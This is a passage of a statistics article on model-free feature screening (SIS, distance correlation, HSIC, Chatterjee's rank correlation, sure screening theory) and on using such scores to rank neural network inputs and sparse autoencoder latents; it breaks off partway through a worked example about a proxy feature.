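# Model-free feature screening and neural networks: ranking inputs and internal units by statistical dependence

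## What is feature screening, and what would it mean to screen a neural network?

Feature screening is a statistical method for shortening a long list of candidate variables. An analyst has a response, such as whether a patient has a disease, and thousands of features that might bear on it, such as the expression level (activity) of each gene. The analyst scores how strongly each feature, taken alone, depends on the response, then keeps the highest-scoring features and discards the rest. Model-free screening does this without assuming that the relationship has a particular form, such as a straight line. Statisticians developed screening for measured data, but one could also use it to rank the many inputs and internal parts of a trained neural network. The meaning of that ranking would depend on what serves as the response and what counts as "relevant".

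### More variables than samples

Statisticians write p for the number of features and n for the number of samples. In genomics p is often far larger than n. One well-known leukemia data set has readings for 7,129 genes from 72 patients, and the task is to tell two types of the disease apart. Ordinary regression can't identify a unique set of coefficients from such data, because when there are more coefficients than samples, infinitely many choices can fit the data perfectly. Irrelevant features can also look relevant by chance. With 60 samples and 1,000 features unrelated to the response, the largest correlation in the sample will typically be a little above 0.4.

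Some methods could already pick out a few variables in this setting. The lasso, for example, is a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. But these methods work on all p variables together, which becomes expensive when p runs to tens of thousands. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, proposed a crude first cut. Their method, sure independence screening (SIS), takes the correlation between each feature and the response, ranks the features by the size of that correlation regardless of sign, and keeps the top d. They suggest n − 1 or n/log n for d, so that fewer features than samples remain. The computing cost grows only in proportion to n times p. The analyst then runs the lasso or a similar method on the survivors. ("Independence" in the name means that each feature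 gets its score independently of the others. It does not mean that the features are statistically independent.)

On the leukemia data, Fan and Lv trained on 38 patients. SIS cut the 7,129 genes to 20, and a penalised regression called SCAD, which shrinks large coefficients less than the lasso does, cut those to 16. The resulting classifier misclassified one of the other 34 patients. An earlier method used 21 genes and misclassified two, which is too small a difference to show which is better. Their simulations are more informative because they chose which variables mattered. In one, 8 of 1,000 features mattered and there were 200 samples. The Dantzig selector, a relative of the lasso, typically kept all 1,000 features on its own. After SIS, it kept a median of 37, and its median estimation error fell from 1.381 to 0.795.

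Screening ranks features but does not determine whether any single one is significant, so a second, finer step has to follow (Liu, Zhong and Li, 2015, *A selective overview of feature screening for ultrahigh-dimensional data*). The second step can remove an irrelevant feature that the first step kept, but it cannot recover a relevant one that the first step dropped, so the first step should err on the side of keeping too many. Fan and Lv say that a method has the sure screening property if it keeps all the important variables with probability tending to one as the sample grows. They proved that SIS has this property for linear models under certain conditions. They also noted that when those conditions fail, an unimportant feature that is strongly correlated with an important one can rank near the top, and an important feature that shows no correlation with the response on its own can be dropped.

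Screening is still used for its original purpose. Filters are methods that rank variables before a model is fitted, and Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, call SIS the most widely used one. VonKaenel, Bramer and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmarking study of feature screening approaches*, tested screening methods on molecular data from studies of type 1 diabetes and note that many developers of these methods recommend the same sequence, a filter that needs little computation followed by a selection method that needs more.

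### Dropping the model

Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and an analyst with thousands of genes rarely has reason to expect straight lines. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2011) made the first model-free proposal in *Model-free feature screening for ultrahigh-dimensional data*. In a linear model, a feature is relevant if its coefficient is not zero. Without a model there are no coefficients, so they needed a new definition. They call a feature active if the probability distribution of the response, given all the features, changes with that feature. For example, a gene that makes the response more variable without changing its average is active. Their score correlates each feature with a yes-or-no variable for whether the response falls below a threshold, then averages the squared result over many thresholds.

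"Model-free" is a slight overstatement here, because the theory still assumes that the active features influence the response through linear combinations. Liu and colleagues describe two routes to model-free screening. One, used here, is to assume a class of models broad enough to include most of the common ones. The other is to use a score from a statistical test of independence, which needs no model. The field has grown a good deal since, and VonKaenel and colleagues list 24 screening methods, 22 of which they class as model-free.

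Zhu and colleagues define the active set (the features that matter) by considering all the features together, but they score each feature separately. This mismatch causes many of screening's failures, and a model-free score does not remove it.

### Networks, units and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a function that computes its output in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The inputs might be gene readings, patches of an image or tokens (pieces of words), and the output might be a probability for each possible label. The numbers the neurons produce for a given input are called its activations.

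The candidates in a screen of a network could be its input features or its neurons. Neurons are awkward candidates because a single neuron often responds in unrelated contexts, a problem known as polysemanticity (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). The common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. An active neuron may therefore reflect the concept of interest or interference from something else (*GPT and Prejudice*, 2025).

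Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate, simple networks that researchers train to undo the overlap. In the textbook form in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an encoder turns a vector x of d activations into a much longer vector c:

c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. A decoder then rebuilds x from c. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt x and large entries in c, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one input. Each entry of c is called a latent, and the hope is that each latent corresponds to roughly one concept. The literature often calls latents "features", which can be confused with the features of the input. "Unit" can cover both neurons and latents, since each is a single number that varies from input to input. However, the network computes its neurons on the way to its output,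 while latents come from a second model attached to the network.

Ready-made SAEs exist for some models. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family of language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Labels or outputs as the response

Every screen needs a response. With a network, the two obvious choices are the label in the data, such as the patient's true diagnosis, and the network's output f(X), such as the probability of disease it computes.

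Ranking input features against the label shows which features predict the label. The calculation doesn't involve the network, so the ranking would be the same for any network. A gene can predict a disease well and still have no effect on a particular network, if that network learned to use a neighbouring gene with the same information. Ranking internal units does involve the network, because it produces their activations. But ranking them against the label only shows which units carry information about the label, and the rest of the network may not use that information. Someone who wants to understand the network's behaviour should rank features or units against its output.

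Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make a closely related distinction between two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could become known. In the observational version, learning an input's value shifts the features correlated with it, as in recorded data, while in the interventional version someone sets the input and the others stay as they were. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso. Ranking by the observational version recovered more of the 40 genes, which suits a biologist choosing what to test next. For a model of loan defaults, the interventional version was more useful to a rejected applicant, because moving the features it ranked highest to their average values lowered the predicted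 risk much further than doing the same with the observational ranking.

Choosing the model's output as the response is not enough to reveal which features the model uses. In another of their examples, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The observational version still gave BMI credit for the model's output, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

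### Three meanings of relevance

The BMI case involves three notions that need separate definitions. A feature has *marginal dependence* with the response if the distribution of the response differs across values of that feature, ignoring all other features. It has *conditional dependence* if the distribution still differs once the values of the other features are given. *Functional reliance* is a property of the function alone. A function f relies on an input if changing only that input changes the output somewhere on a stated domain. For example, max(0, x − 10) relies on x if the domain includes values above 10, but not otherwise.

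Suppose that f(X) = X1 and that a second input, X2, has a correlation of 0.9 with X1. X2 then has the same correlation with the output, so it is marginally dependent on the output and a screen will rank it high. But X1 fully determines the output, so X2 is conditionally independent of the output given X1. Changing X2 while holding X1 fixed also leaves f unchanged, so f does not rely on X2. X2 is a proxy, a feature that depends on the response only through its correlation with a feature that matters.

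Conditioning on the other features makes dependence agree with reliance in this example, but not in general. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same function but make X2 an exact copy of X1. X1 then adds nothing once X2 is given, so the output is conditionally independent of each input given the other, even though f is just X1. *Feature Importance* (2023) describes the same problem for linear models. Dropping a feature that others can perfectly replace does not reduce accuracy, so a user could wrongly conclude that the function does not depend on it.

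A function can also rely on an input that has no marginal dependence with the response. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose is G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise, where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. C is independent of the label Y, but the best predictor of Y needs C, because subtracting 0.4C from G removes the effect of the meal. The result, 85 + 40Y + noise, is independent of C, so the predictor's output is too. A marginal screen of recorded data would therefore miss C whether the analyst used the label or the predictor's output as the response, however sensitive the score.

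### What a trained network allows

VonKaenel and colleagues leave deep learning out of their benchmark. They reason that screening is for data with far more features than samples, while people mostly use neural networks where samples are plentiful. This fairly describes how people build predictors, but studying an existing network differs from genomics in ways that mostly help screening.

A network's output can be noiseless. Two patients with identical gene readings may respond differently to a drug, but a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, unless its users add randomness on purpose, as when a chatbot picks its next word by chance. Researchers can also query the network as many times as their budget allows, so n is no longer limited by how many patients a hospital can recruit. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists first among the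 advantages over brain research that a researcher can record every neuron's response to arbitrarily many stimuli. More samples shrink the chance correlations that trouble genomics, but they don't remove a proxy's correlation with the output, which for X2 in the example above stays at 0.9 however many samples are drawn.

Being able to set the inputs solves the problem with X2. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The patient's age and blood pressure may be related through causes that nobody understands, but the numbers typed into the network cause only its output, and an experimenter can choose them freely. Drawing X2 independently of X1 reduces its correlation with the output to zero. Because the output is noiseless, two inputs that differ in only one coordinate and give different outputs prove that the network relies on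 that coordinate. Failing to find such a pair is much weaker evidence that the network ignores the coordinate, since the output might change at inputs nobody has tried.

Setting inputs freely can produce combinations that never occur, such as a very large waist with a very low BMI, a problem that Chen and colleagues also discuss. A network may rely on an input only at such points, and whether that counts depends on the range of input combinations the analyst has in mind.

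## How can dependence be measured without assuming a model?

A screen ranks features by a single score, so it can only find the kinds of dependence that the score responds to. Fan and Lv's SIS uses the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (sd(X) · sd(Y))

Pearson correlation takes about n steps to compute for each feature and reaches 1 or −1 only when the points lie on a straight line. But a correlation of zero does not mean that the variables are independent. Suppose that a feature X equals −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, and that the response is Y = X². X determines Y completely, but Y falls as X goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount from 0 to 1, so the correlation is 0 and SIS would rank X among the irrelevant features.

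### Thresholds and transformations

With X standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, the thresholding index of Zhu and colleagues is

ω = average over t of cov(X, 1(Y < t))²

where 1(Y < t) equals 1 if the response is below t and 0 otherwise, and the thresholds t follow the distribution of Y itself. Only the order of the responses matters, so a few huge responses do little harm. After sorting, the calculation takes about n log n steps.

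The index is zero exactly when the average of X is the same at every value of the response, so it can detect more than linear relationships. For example, if the noise in Y grows with X, extreme responses tend to come with large values of X, and the index is positive. But in the Y = X² example, X averages 0 both when Y = 0 and when Y = 1, so this index is 0 too and misses the relationship, even though it is model-free.

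One solution is to transform the variables before correlating them. The maximum correlation is the highest Pearson correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. Huang and Zhu (2014), in *Model-Free Sure Screening via Maximum Correlation*, point out that for Y = X² with a normally distributed X, the Pearson correlation is 0 and the maximum correlation is 1. It is also 1 in the three-value example, because squaring X reproduces Y. The drawback is that computing it requires a search over functions. Huang and Zhu do this by fitting curves made of polynomial pieces, and the result depends on how many pieces the analyst allows.

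### Distance correlation, worked by hand

Distance correlation needs no such search, because it works with the distances between pairs of samples. Let (X′, Y′) be an independent copy of (X, Y). The squared distance covariance is

dcov²(X, Y) = S1 + S2 − 2·S3

S1 = E(|X − X′| · |Y − Y′|)

S2 = E|X − X′| · E|Y − Y′|

S3 = E[ E(|X − X′| given X) · E(|Y − Y′| given Y) ]

The distance correlation is dcov(X, Y) / √(dcov(X, X) · dcov(Y, Y)), which lies between 0 and 1. Li, Zhong and Zhu (2012), in *Feature Screening via Distance Correlation Learning*, proposed it for screening because it is zero if and only if the variables are independent, provided that both have finite means, and because for two normal variables it increases with the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. On normal data, the two scores therefore give the same population ranking. Distance correlation also works for groups of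 features and multivariate responses, since distances can be computed between vectors.

In practice, one writes down the distance between every pair of samples, centres the two tables of distances, multiplies them entry by entry and takes the average. Centring means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the overall mean. In the Y = X² example the three values of X are equally likely, so a table with three rows gives the exact population answer:

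| Row | Distances in X | Distances in Y | Centred X, times 9 | Centred Y, times 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −10, 2, 8 | −2, 4, −2 |
| X = 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, −4, 2 | 4, −8, 4 |
| X = 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 8, 2, −10 | −2, 4, −2 |

For instance, the row means for X are 1, 2/3 and 1, and the overall mean is 8/9, so the top-left entry becomes 0 − 1 − 1 + 8/9 = −10/9. The nine products of centred entries average 8/81, which is dcov²(X, Y). (The three-term formula agrees: 36/81 + 32/81 − 60/81.) Multiplying the X table by itself gives 40/81, and the Y table by itself gives 16/81. The squared distance correlation is therefore

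8 / √(40 · 16) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

and the distance correlation is about 0.56. It is well below 1 even though X determines Y, because distance correlation reaches 1 only for straight lines. Its size is not a measure of how well X predicts Y.

### Kernels and HSIC

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²), equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

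Kernels are useful because they apply many transformations at once. The kernel (1 + xx′)² equals 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′², which is the dot product of the lists (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·x′, x′²). It therefore compares values of x² as well as x, without computing either list. For the Gaussian kernel, the corresponding lists are infinitely long.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the sum of the squared covariances between every item on X's list and every item on Y's list. In the example, with the kernel (1 + xx′)² for X and the plain product yy′ for Y, it is

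2·cov(X, Y)² + cov(X², Y)² = 0 + (2/9)² = 4/81

With plain products as the kernels for both variables, HSIC would equal cov(X, Y)², which is 0 here, so what HSIC can detect depends on the choice of kernel. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) use HSIC to rank patches of an image. They note that HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent, provided the kernels are universal, meaning rich enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. The Gaussian kernel is universal.

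In terms of the kernels k for X and l for Y, the formula is

HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′) · l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] · E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[ E(k(X, X′) given X) · E(l(Y, Y′) given Y) ]

These are the three terms of the distance covariance with similarities in place of distances. To estimate HSIC from n samples, let K and L be the n-by-n tables of similarities, and let H be the table with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. The estimate is

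tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying by H on both sides carries out the same row-and-column centring as in the worked example, and the cost is about n² steps per feature. Unlike a correlation, HSIC has no fixed scale. With Gaussian kernels and σ = 1, the example gives 0.014, and another bandwidth would give another number. An analyst who compares features measured in different units should standardise them first, or divide by √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)).

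### Projections, balls and ranks

Projection correlation puts thresholds on both variables. For a single feature and response, it averages the squared covariance of 1(X ≤ x) and 1(Y ≤ y) over the data points (x, y) and over both directions of each inequality. It then normalises the result as distance correlation does. For vector variables, it also averages over all directions of projection onto a line.

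Liu, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Feature Screening and FDR Control with Knockoff Features*, screen features with projection correlation because it needs no assumption about means or variances. Their formula uses only the angles between data points. When each variable is a single number, every angle is 0 or 180 degrees, so only the order of the values matters. For jointly continuous variables, the measure is zero only if they are independent, but Liu and colleagues warn that it can also be zero for dependent discrete variables. Computing the formula over triples of n samples takes about n³ steps.

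Ball correlation measures dependence by counting neighbours. For each pair of samples i and j, it uses one interval centred on x_i that just reaches x_j and another centred on y_i that just reaches y_j. In several dimensions, these intervals become balls. If a is the share of samples inside the first interval, b the share inside the second and c the share inside both, then c should be close to a·b under independence. The squared ball covariance is the average of (c − a·b)² over all pairs, and normalising it in the usual way gives the ball correlation. For ordinary numerical variables, the ball correlation is zero only under independence. The variables need not have finite means, because shares always lie between 0 and 1. Counting directly takes about n³ steps for n samples, but faster algorithms exist.

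Chatterjee's rank correlation is much cheaper. Sort the samples by X, and let r_i be the rank of the i-th sample's response. Without ties, the estimate is

ξ(X, Y) = 1 − 3 · (sum of |r_{i+1} − r_i|) / (n² − 1)

If Y follows X closely, neighbouring samples have similar responses, so the jumps in rank are small and ξ is near 1. If the two are unrelated, the jumps average about n/3 and ξ is near 0. In the population, ξ is the share of the variance of 1(Y ≥ t) that X explains, combined over all thresholds t. It is 0 only under independence and 1 only if Y is a function of X. Sorting takes about n log n steps. ξ is not symmetric. In the example, ξ(X, Y) is 1 but ξ(Y, X) is only 1/4, because Y = 1 does not determine the sign of X.

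| Measure | Population value is zero when | Value for Y = X² | Steps per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | there is no straight-line trend | 0 | n |
| Index of Zhu and colleagues | X has the same mean at every Y | 0 | n log n |
| Distance correlation | X and Y are independent | 0.56 | n² |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernels, σ = 1 | X and Y are independent | 0.014 | n² |
| Projection correlation | X and Y are independent, if jointly continuous | 0.52 | n³ |
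| Ball correlation | X and Y are independent | 0.55 | n³ if counted directly |
| Chatterjee's ξ(X, Y) | X and Y are independent | 1 | n log n |

The values in different rows are on different scales, so a higher value does not mean a better measure. The number of steps each measure takes matters more, because a screen repeats the calculation for every feature. With 10,000 samples, n log n is roughly 100,000 steps, n² is 100 million and n³ is a trillion. For distance correlation between two single variables, sorting-based algorithms take about n log n steps.

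Chatterjee's original estimate needs many samples to detect weak dependence. Deng and Zhang (2022), in *Model-Free, Monotone Invariant and Computationally Efficient Feature Screening with Data-adaptive Threshold*, cut the sorted samples into slices and compare all the responses within each slice. Chen, Peng and Zhou (2026), in *Model-free Feature Screening via Revised Chatterjee's Rank Correlation*, compare each sample with its next M neighbours, where M is about √n, and take the larger of the estimates for the two directions. They designed their method for survival times, some of which are censored, meaning that the patient was still alive when observation ended.

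Features with different distributions may not have comparable scores. To address this, Cheng, Li and Ke (2026), in *Model-free and Distributionally Robust Feature Screening with False Discovery Control*, convert each variable to ranks, then replace each rank with the value that a standard normal variable would have at that rank. Their score, Copula Divergence, is the Wasserstein distance between the resulting joint distribution and that of two independent normal variables. This is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Stretching or squeezing a variable without changing the order of its values leaves the score unchanged. The definition assumes continuous variables.

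### Noise, heavy tails and mostly-zero features

"Zero only under independence" describes the population value, which would take unlimited data to know exactly. An estimate from a sample is almost never exactly zero. The usual estimate of distance correlation also cannot be negative, so chance alone pushes it upwards. With a sample of size n, the squared estimate for two independent normal variables averages about 3.2/n, which at n = 100 corresponds to a distance correlation of about 0.18. For a yes-or-no feature and a normal response, the average is nearer 1.8/n. An irrelevant continuous feature therefore scores slightly higher on average than an irrelevant binary one. A bias-corrected version of distance correlation removes this difference.

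Heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values, cause more trouble for scores that use the values themselves. A single extreme sample can dominate a table of distances. The Cauchy distribution, a standard test case, has no finite mean, so the population distance correlation does not exist. Huang and Zhu simulated a response equal to X1·exp(X2) plus noise, with 200 samples and 1,000 features. With normal features, distance correlation ranked X1 and X2 first and second. With Cauchy features and no noise, an analyst using distance correlation would have had to keep 412 features on average to include both, compared with 15 to 19 for maximum correlation, depending on the algorithm.

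Rank-based scores are robust to extreme values, but ties cause problems because tied samples have no order. The latents of a sparse autoencoder produce many ties because they are exactly zero on most inputs. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 tokens contains about ten non-zero values, and any score depends on those ten.

Some of the measures have further problems with a variable that is mostly zero. For HSIC, Novello and colleagues follow a common practice and use the response's median as its kernel bandwidth. If the response is mostly zero, its median is zero, and a Gaussian kernel with zero bandwidth is undefined.

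Suppose a latent is either on or off, and is on exactly when a continuous response is in its top fraction q. The association could hardly be stronger, but the population value of Chatterjee's correlation, ξ(latent, response), is only 2q(1 − q), or about 0.02 when q = 1%. With 1,000 samples, the original estimate for an unrelated feature varies around zero with a standard deviation that is also about 0.02, so the latent would be hard to distinguish from noise. A latent that is on half the time could score up to 0.5, so the ranking would favour latents that are often active. In the other direction, ξ(response, latent) is 1 because the response determines whether the latent is on. This is a good reason to take the larger of the two values, as Chen and colleagues do.

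Copula Divergence fails in the opposite way, because it would give high scores to irrelevant sparse latents. If 99% of a latent's values are zero, those zeros all get the same rank, and the conversion to normal values puts them at 2.33 instead of spreading them out around 0. The result is far from a normal distribution whether or not the latent is related to the response. Breaking ties at random would avoid this. Cheng and colleagues report that their method still worked when they included features with rounded values, but rounding usually creates much smaller groups of tied values than a latent that is almost always zero.

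### Simulations

The usual measure of success in a simulation is the minimum model size, which is the number of top-ranked features one must keep to include every active one. With four active features, the best possible value is 4. If a score ranks two of them near the top but the other two at random among 2,000 features, the median minimum model size will be about 1,400. The table gives medians over repeated simulations.

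| Simulation | n | p | Active | Pearson | Distance correlation | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: nearly linear | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Zhu index: 5 |
| Same, with the product X1·X2 | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,180.5 | 24.5 | Zhu index: 1,386 |
| Same, one feature affects only the noise | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,166 | 9 | Zhu index: 797 |
| Liu and colleagues: linear, Cauchy features | 100 | 5,000 | 5 | 81.5 | 42.5 | Projection: 6 |
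| Same authors: counts with an exponential mean | 100 | 5,000 | 5 | 1,210.5 | 893.5 | Projection: 5 |
| Deng and Zhang: product, square and uneven noise | 256 | 1,000 | 4 | not tested | 721 | Slices of 2: 144; slices of 32: 4 |
| Cheng and colleagues: linear | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 8 | 9 | Copula Divergence: 10 |
| Same authors: sum of nonlinear effects | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,299 | 1,054 | Copula Divergence: 4 |

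When the true relationship is close to linear, Pearson correlation does about as well as anything else, and a more general score can do worse. In a harder linear simulation by Huang and Zhu, with 12 active features out of 1,000 and 200 samples, Pearson correlation had to keep 119 features on average to capture the active ones, compared with 195 for distance correlation and about 490 for maximum correlation.

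In simulations by Li and colleagues, the Zhu index shows the same weakness as in the Y = X² example. In the third row of the table, the size of the noise depends on |X22|, so large positive and large negative values have the same effect. The index ranked X22 among the top 37 features in only 5% of runs, compared with 99% for distance correlation.

The large failures of distance correlation further down the table have a different cause. The response depends strongly on the features, but a few extreme responses dominate the distances. These extremes arise because the mean response in the count data of Liu and colleagues is exp(2(X1 + … + X5)), and the simulation with nonlinear effects by Cheng and colleagues contains the term 2·exp(5·X4). Converting the response to ranks first would be an obvious remedy and would not affect whether the variables are independent. Neither group compared its method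 with distance correlation on ranks, so their results support using ranks more strongly than they support projection correlation or Copula Divergence in particular. Liu and colleagues did include the bias-corrected distance correlation, which cut the median with Cauchy features from 42.5 to 6, level with projection correlation. On the count data, its median was still 266.5.

The layout of the simulations also makes the active features easier to find. In both of those nonlinear designs, the active features sit next to one another and neighbouring features are correlated, so a feature with a weak effect of its own also shows dependence on the response through its neighbours. Active features scattered among thousands of unrelated ones would be harder to find. Each comparison in the table comes from researchers who were proposing one of the measures compared.

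Chen and colleagues' own method had mixed results in their survival-time simulations, which used 2,000 features. In one design, the logarithm of the survival time depended on X1, X2 and the square of X7. With 200 samples and 30% of the times censored, the median number of features needed was 3 for HSIC, 4 for a version of distance correlation adapted to censoring, and 4 or 5 for the revised Chatterjee correlation. A version of the Zhu index needed 879, as expected with a squared term. In another design, a transformed survival time was linear in four features. With 200 samples and 20% censored, the same version of the Zhu index needed only 4, HSIC needed 5, and the revised Chatterjee correlation needed between 41 and 65, depending on M. No measure in these studies is best in every case. For a first pass over data of unknown shape, a rank-based score that can detect any kind of dependence seems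 the safest choice, as long as the features have few ties.

### What "model-free" leaves in place

With these scores, the analyst need not assume a form for the regression but must still make assumptions about how the features depend on one another. Zhu and colleagues prove that their index ranks active features first under a "linearity condition" on the features, which holds, for example, when the features are jointly normal. Li and colleagues' guarantee requires each active feature, taken alone, to have at least a certain distance correlation with the response. That correlation depends partly on how the feature relates to the other features.

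For their strongest result, a correct ranking, Liu and colleagues also assume that every active feature has a clearly higher population score than every inactive one. A close proxy for an active feature can easily violate that assumption, and a more sensitive measure does not help, because the proxy's dependence on the response is real.

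## What does sure screening guarantee, and what do correlated features do to it?

Sure screening means that, with a large enough sample, a screen will almost certainly keep every active feature. This guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which correlations among the features can violate whichever score the analyst uses.

### The theorem for distance correlation

Li and colleagues proved the sure screening property for distance correlation. Their screen uses n samples to estimate ω_k, the population squared distance correlation between feature k and the response. It keeps the feature if the estimate is at least c·n^(−κ), for constants c > 0 and 0 ≤ κ < 1/2. Like Zhu and colleagues, Li and colleagues define active features by considering all the features together.

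The first condition is that every active feature, taken alone, must have a minimum signal of ω_k ≥ 2c·n^(−κ), which is twice the threshold. If κ = 0, this minimum is fixed. A larger κ lets it shrink as the sample grows. With κ = 1/4, for example, a sample 16 times as large allows a signal half as strong.

The second condition rules out heavy tails. For some small s > 0, the average of exp(s·X_k²) must stay below a single finite bound for all features, and the same average for the response must also be finite. Normal and bounded variables satisfy this, but Cauchy and exponential variables do not. The error bound that Cheng and colleagues prove for Copula Divergence needs no such condition, because converting ranks to normal values gives every variable the same tails.

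Finally, the number of features p can't grow too fast with the sample size n, because log p must grow more slowly than n^((1−2κ)/3). This limit is generous. With κ = 1/4 it is n^(1/6), so a sample 64 times as large lets log p almost double, for example from p = 2,000 to nearly 4 million. If the features and the response are bounded, the limit rises to n^(1−2κ), and a sample only four times as large has the same effect.

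### How the proof works

The proof first shows that a single estimate is unlikely to be far from its population value. Distance covariance consists of averages over pairs and triples of samples, and averages of bounded quantities settle down quickly. Distances have no upper bound, so Li and colleagues split their products at a limit M, proportional to n^γ. For the products below M, the chance that the average is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m/M²), where m is about n/2. Products above M occur only if some sample is extreme, and the tail condition makes the chance of that at most a constant times n·exp(−sM/4). With ε proportional to n^(−κ), the chance of a large error for one feature is of order

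exp(−c1·n^(1−2(κ+γ))) + n·exp(−c2·n^γ)

Raising γ shrinks the second term but enlarges the first. The best compromise is γ = (1−2κ)/3, which is the exponent in the limit on p.

The next step is a union bound, which holds however the features depend on one another. The chance that at least one of p estimates has a large error is at most p times the largest chance for any one of them. This product tends to zero as long as log p stays within the limit.

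For the last step, suppose that every active feature has ω_k of at least 0.10 and that the threshold is 0.05. The screen can lose an active feature only if it underestimates that feature's ω_k by more than 0.05. With four active features and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that error for each, the chance of losing any of them is at most 4 in 10,000.

This step involves only the active features, so the bound on the probability of losing one contains the number of active features but not p. Inactive features can't push an active feature below a fixed threshold, although they can pass it themselves. The limit on p ensures that the estimates for inactive features are also accurate, so few of them pass by chance.

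### What the usual cut-off keeps

An analyst can't compute the threshold, because c and κ depend on the unknown population. Analysts usually keep the top n/log n features instead, using the natural logarithm. For n = 200 this is 200/5.3, or 37 after rounding down. With 2,000 candidates, the screen keeps just under 2% of them. With 5,000 candidates it still keeps 37, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of candidates p, the number of active features or the strength of their signals.

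Under this rule, a feature is kept only if it ranks high enough against the others, so p matters again. Li and colleagues simulated a model with a product X1·X2 and four active features. The top 37 features by distance correlation included all four in 58% of runs with 2,000 candidates and 46% with 5,000. Keeping 111 features raised these figures to 82% and 68%. When the relationship was nearly linear, keeping 37 features was enough in about 95% of runs for either p. The theorem can't give such percentages because its constants are unspecified.

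### Keeping, ranking and selecting

Even a screen that keeps all p features has the sure screening property. Fan, Feng and Song (2011), in *Nonparametric Independence Screening in Sparse Ultra-High Dimensional Additive Models*, therefore call the property "not insightful" unless false selections are also controlled. Two stronger guarantees control them, but both restrict how active and inactive features may be related.

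| Guarantee | What happens with probability tending to one | What it requires in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Sure screening | The screen keeps every active feature | A minimum marginal signal for each active feature |
| Rank consistency | Every active feature scores higher than every inactive one | A gap between the lowest active score and the highest inactive score |
| Exact selection | The screen keeps the active features and no others | A gap, and a threshold that falls inside it |

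In *Model-Free Conditional Feature Screening with Exposure Variables*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2018) prove sure screening and rank consistency separately for a conditional version of the Zhu index. For sure screening, they let the weakest active signal shrink as the sample size n grows. For rank consistency, they also assume that the weakest active score exceeds a quantity that depends on the correlations between active and inactive features. If those correlations are all zero, the quantity is zero and the assumption holds automatically.

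Exact selection requires a usable threshold as well as a correct ranking. Fan, Feng and Song obtain exact selection by assuming partial orthogonality, meaning that the inactive features are independent of the active ones. The inactive features then have population scores of zero, and a threshold that shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows will separate the two groups. Genes that act together and many units of a neural network are unlikely to meet this condition.

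Even without partial orthogonality, the number of features that can score well is limited. If the features are uncorrelated with one another, their squared correlations with the response can't add up to more than 1, so at most 25 of them can have a correlation of 0.2 or more. If they are correlated, the limit on the sum rises from 1 to the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which measures how much variation they share. For 2,000 features that all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, this eigenvalue is 1 + 1,999 × 0.5, or about 1,000. The limit of 25 features then rises to about 25,000, which is more than the 2,000 features being screened.

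Fan and colleagues use a similar argument for their screen, which fits a smooth curve to the response for each feature. They show that the number of features it keeps is at most of order n^(2κ) times the largest eigenvalue. For SIS, Fan and Lv assume that this eigenvalue grows no faster than a power of n, which rules out strong collinearity.

### A proxy that outranks a real signal

Let X1 and X2 be independent features with variance 1, and let Y = X1 + αX2, where α is between 0 and 1. A third feature, P, also has variance 1. It has a correlation of ρ with both X1 and X2 but no effect of its own. The covariances with the response are

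cov(X1, Y) = 1

cov(X2, Y) = α

cov(P, Y) = ρ + αρ = ρ(1 + α)

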